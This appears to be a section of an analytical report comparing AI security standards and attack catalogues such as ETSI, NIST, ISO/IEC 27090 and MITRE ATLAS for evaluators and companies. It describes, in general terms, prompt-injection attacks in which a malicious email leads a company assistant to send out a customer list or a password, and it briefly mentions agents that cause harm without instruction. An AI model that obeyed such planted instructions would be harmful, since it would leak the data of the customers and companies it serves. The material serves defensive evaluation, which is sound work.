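The researchers agreed well on what to count as a concern, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.84 and 0.90. This shows that they read the documents in the same way, but not that an attacker could exploit what they found. For example, one concern is that the ICO's toolkit asks for information to be "easily accessible and easy to understand" without defining either term, but this vagueness gives an attacker little help.

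Madhavan and colleagues acknowledge that none of the three documents is a security standard. They chose these documents because companies use them as if they were security standards. This is a good reason to warn the companies, but the number of gaps is a poor way to judge documents that are not security standards.

The root causes are more informative than the scores. Across the three documents, 60 concerns are about processes with missing instructions, 33 about ambiguous wording, 12 about controls that nobody could enforce and 31 about weak protection of data. The first two groups make up about two thirds of the concerns, and in both the reader can't tell exactly what to do. ETSI's requirement to "withstand" attacks has the same problem, even though ETSI's document is meant to be a security standard.

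A better method would be to take a fixed list of attacks and check which ones each standard requires a defence against. The result would still depend on how researchers treat general clauses. For example, ETSI's standard covers prompt injection only if its general clause on adversarial attacks counts. A fair study would publish results both with and without such clauses.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, reviews more documents in *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems* (2025) but doesn't count gaps. The paper's contributors work for companies such as Google, Cisco and Amazon. They consider NIST's guidance strong on identifying risks but thin on how to reduce them. OWASP's list for language models gives advice a team can apply at once, but it covers only those models. The contributors write that ATLAS lacks countermeasures like those in D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defences.

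The last judgement is too harsh, since ATLAS listed 26 mitigations by September 2025, though in general terms. Some contributors also have a commercial interest in the review's claim that companies urgently need AI security products, because their employers sell them. Still, the review's main complaint, that security teams have to improvise the details, agrees with what Madhavan's team found in other documents.

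### Requirements without a reliable control

ETSI requires a system to withstand adversarial attacks, but no known method makes a language model ignore all instructions planted in emails. CoSAI attributes this to instructions and data being mixed in the model's input.

NIST doesn't promise a solution either. It recommends continually monitoring and updating guardrails, which implies that some attacks will succeed before anyone updates the defence.

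New attacks also enter the catalogues faster than new defences. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that the project that added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques to ATLAS also added more than ten mitigations. One mitigation can counter many techniques, so the ratio is less worrying than it looks. For example, narrowing the company assistant's database rights limits the harm from every attack that goes through the assistant. But a listed mitigation may not work, as Nasr's team showed by defeating 12 published defences.

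The company does have a reliable control against the theft of the customer list. The software around the model can block email to outside addresses once the assistant has read outside text. But the assistant could then no longer answer customers' emails, which may be why the company wanted the assistant.

An evaluator should therefore record whether a reliable control exists, what the company would give up by using it, and why the company did without it. A company that left out a control with few drawbacks has been careless. If the only reliable control would remove the assistant's main function, managers have to decide whether to keep using the assistant, and they should know its attack success rate before deciding.

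Responding to a successful attack is difficult too. In a conventional incident, the security team can disconnect an infected computer or block the attacker's address. CoSAI notes that neither helps when the attack consists of ordinary language. It recommends slowing down access to the model, filtering its output for sensitive data and keeping the prompts and answers as evidence. The team then has to find out which decisions the model influenced during the attack, and watch its behaviour for some time before trusting it again.

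NIST reached a similar conclusion after its workshop on AI incidents. In its report, NIST warns that conventional response procedures "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. NIST plans to revise its incident response guidance and examine what systems should log, but it has set no deadlines. A company that must show this year that it can respond to attacks on its AI assistant will have to write much of the procedure itself.

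Workshop participants also pointed out that keeping prompts, outputs and records of tool use for investigators can expose sensitive information. If the company logs every email the assistant reads, the log becomes a second copy of its customers' data, so the evaluator should add the log to the assets in the threat model.

### Attacks that cross from one document to another

The European draft leaves conventional security to other standards, and many evaluators divide the work the same way. Because attackers don't follow this division, protection may be weakest where one document's coverage ends and another's is supposed to begin.

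Code hidden in a model file is one example. In their comparison, Kiribuchi and colleagues found this attack in ATLAS but not in NIST's taxonomy. The European draft defines it under the name "model deserialization attack". An evaluator who works from NIST's list might leave the file to the network team, whose virus scanner may not be able to read model files. Each team could then reasonably believe the other had checked it.

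Assessing the risk from Rowhammer requires both the cloud provider, who alone can examine the server's memory, and an evaluator, who can test how a few corrupted weights would change the model's answers. *A Systems Perspective on Compound AI Threats and Countermeasures* (2024) warned that a critical weakness in one component can undo the security of the whole system. It also found no accepted way of classifying attacks on AI across hardware, software and models, so the provider and the evaluator may not have a common name for what they are looking for.

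Conventional guidance can leave the same kind of gap. In zero trust security, the network checks every request, even from users who are already inside. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's model for introducing zero trust explicitly excludes recommendations on integrating AI, as CoSAI points out. If a malicious email makes the company assistant ask for the customer list, the request comes from a valid account with the right permissions. A check on the account alone would let it through, because the account doesn't show that a stranger wrote the instruction.

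The contents of ATT&CK and ATLAS also increasingly overlap. MITRE added AI-focused techniques to ATT&CK in October 2026, along with a campaign in which attackers used AI to help breach Mexican government systems. ATLAS already includes conventional techniques such as searching for stored passwords. Two teams that divide their work by catalogue could therefore both test one technique and both skip another, each assuming that the other team had tested it.

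An evaluator can find gaps between standards and known attacks by taking the highest-ranked attacks in the threat model and writing down which document covers each step and who tests it. The evaluator should look most closely at steps where either answer differs from the previous step. For example, when an assistant emails an administrator's password to a stranger, responsibility passes from the people who test the model to those who test the network. Someone should try that password on the real login page or an exact copy of it.

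Definitions built on a malicious outsider also leave out AI agents that do harm without anyone's instruction, for which NIST plans separate guidance.

Even documents on the same subject can be hard to use together. CoSAI says teams lose time reconciling the terms of overlapping frameworks. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, says its students get different answers from sources they respect when they ask which AI security framework to follow. That experience is one reason SANS joined MOSAIC, the group trying to agree on common definitions.

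### Years for a standard, months for a catalogue

Work on ISO/IEC 27090 began in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, and the standard was still a final draft in 2026. ISO standards usually take three years or more, according to ISO27001security.

The catalogues change much faster. MITRE's *Version History* shows a major release of ATT&CK every April and October, so version 20 in October 2026 was the seventh in three years. MITRE updated ATLAS or its website in 15 months between January 2022 and October 2025, and has since moved to monthly releases.

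Counting releases exaggerates the difference, because many changes to ATT&CK have nothing to do with AI and some ATLAS updates only affected the website. Following one attack is more useful. ATLAS has had an entry on misusing an agent's tools since October 2023. The European draft is due for publication more than three years later, in January 2027. It defines prompt injection but has only one subclause on threats to generative AI.

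A general requirement stays applicable longer than a specific one. ETSI's clause on adversarial attacks will still cover next year's malicious emails, whatever they look like, while the three attacks ETSI names as examples for threat modelling already leave out the one most likely to hurt the company assistant. The clause lasts because it doesn't specify any attacks, but for the same reason two evaluators can reach opposite verdicts under it. A standard that listed 200 emails to test would lead both evaluators to the same verdict, but the list would be out of date within months.

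There are good reasons to keep standards slow and general. Developers need to know, while designing a product, what a laboratory will require when it tests the product months later. If the requirements changed every month, a product could fail because of an attack published the week before, and customers couldn't compare it with a rival product tested earlier in the year. The slow procedure also gives national bodies and companies a chance to object before a document can affect them, whereas MITRE can add a technique to ATLAS without asking the companies that would have to defend against it.

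ISO27001security, despite its impatience with ISO, also argues that later editions of a standard keep what worked and drop what didn't, and that the best standards eventually give a market something stable to build on. This is convincing for requirements that have changed little in decades, such as limiting permissions, keeping logs and naming a person in charge, but much less so for anything that depends on how attackers currently word their emails.

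One remedy is for the standard to contain only the lasting requirements and refer to a catalogue for the attacks. The reference could be dated, meaning it points to a particular edition, or undated, meaning it points to the latest one. A dated reference to the July 2026 release of ATLAS would be clear, but it would start to go out of date immediately. An undated reference would stay current, but every new release from MITRE would change what the standard requires.

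In the EU, an undated reference to ATLAS in a harmonised standard would be legally awkward, because a product's presumption of conformity would partly depend on attacks that the Commission had never reviewed. MITRE, an American non-profit, would in effect be changing the conditions for selling AI systems in Europe every month without a vote. Companies would also have a new reason to influence the catalogue. Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 organisations for contributing to ATLAS, including Microsoft and several security companies. Their expertise is valuable, but a supplier whose product fails against a technique might prefer MITRE to rate that technique as only Feasible.

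Common Criteria evaluations suggest a way round part of the problem. Under the Swedish certification body's rule on repeating old searches, the duty to search the vulnerability databases stays the same while the databases change. A standard for AI systems could likewise require the evaluator to select attacks from a recognised catalogue by a fixed rule, for example:

- Use the release that was current three months before testing began.
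- Include every technique that applies to the system's type and has at least the rating Demonstrated.
- Give a reason for each technique left out.

The three months would give developers time to prepare, and the rating would keep them from having to argue about attacks that have worked only in research. But the rule would miss an attack that criminals adopted last week. It would also depend on ratings that are sometimes wrong, such as the one for deepfake phishing. Someone would still have to decide which catalogues to recognise, though the Commission could review that choice once instead of every month.

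A private contract avoids most of the legal difficulty because the buyer and the supplier can agree on any catalogue they like. The company could require its outside developer to test each new version of the model against the latest ATLAS release. The contract should also settle who pays for the repair if a previously acceptable model fails against a new release.
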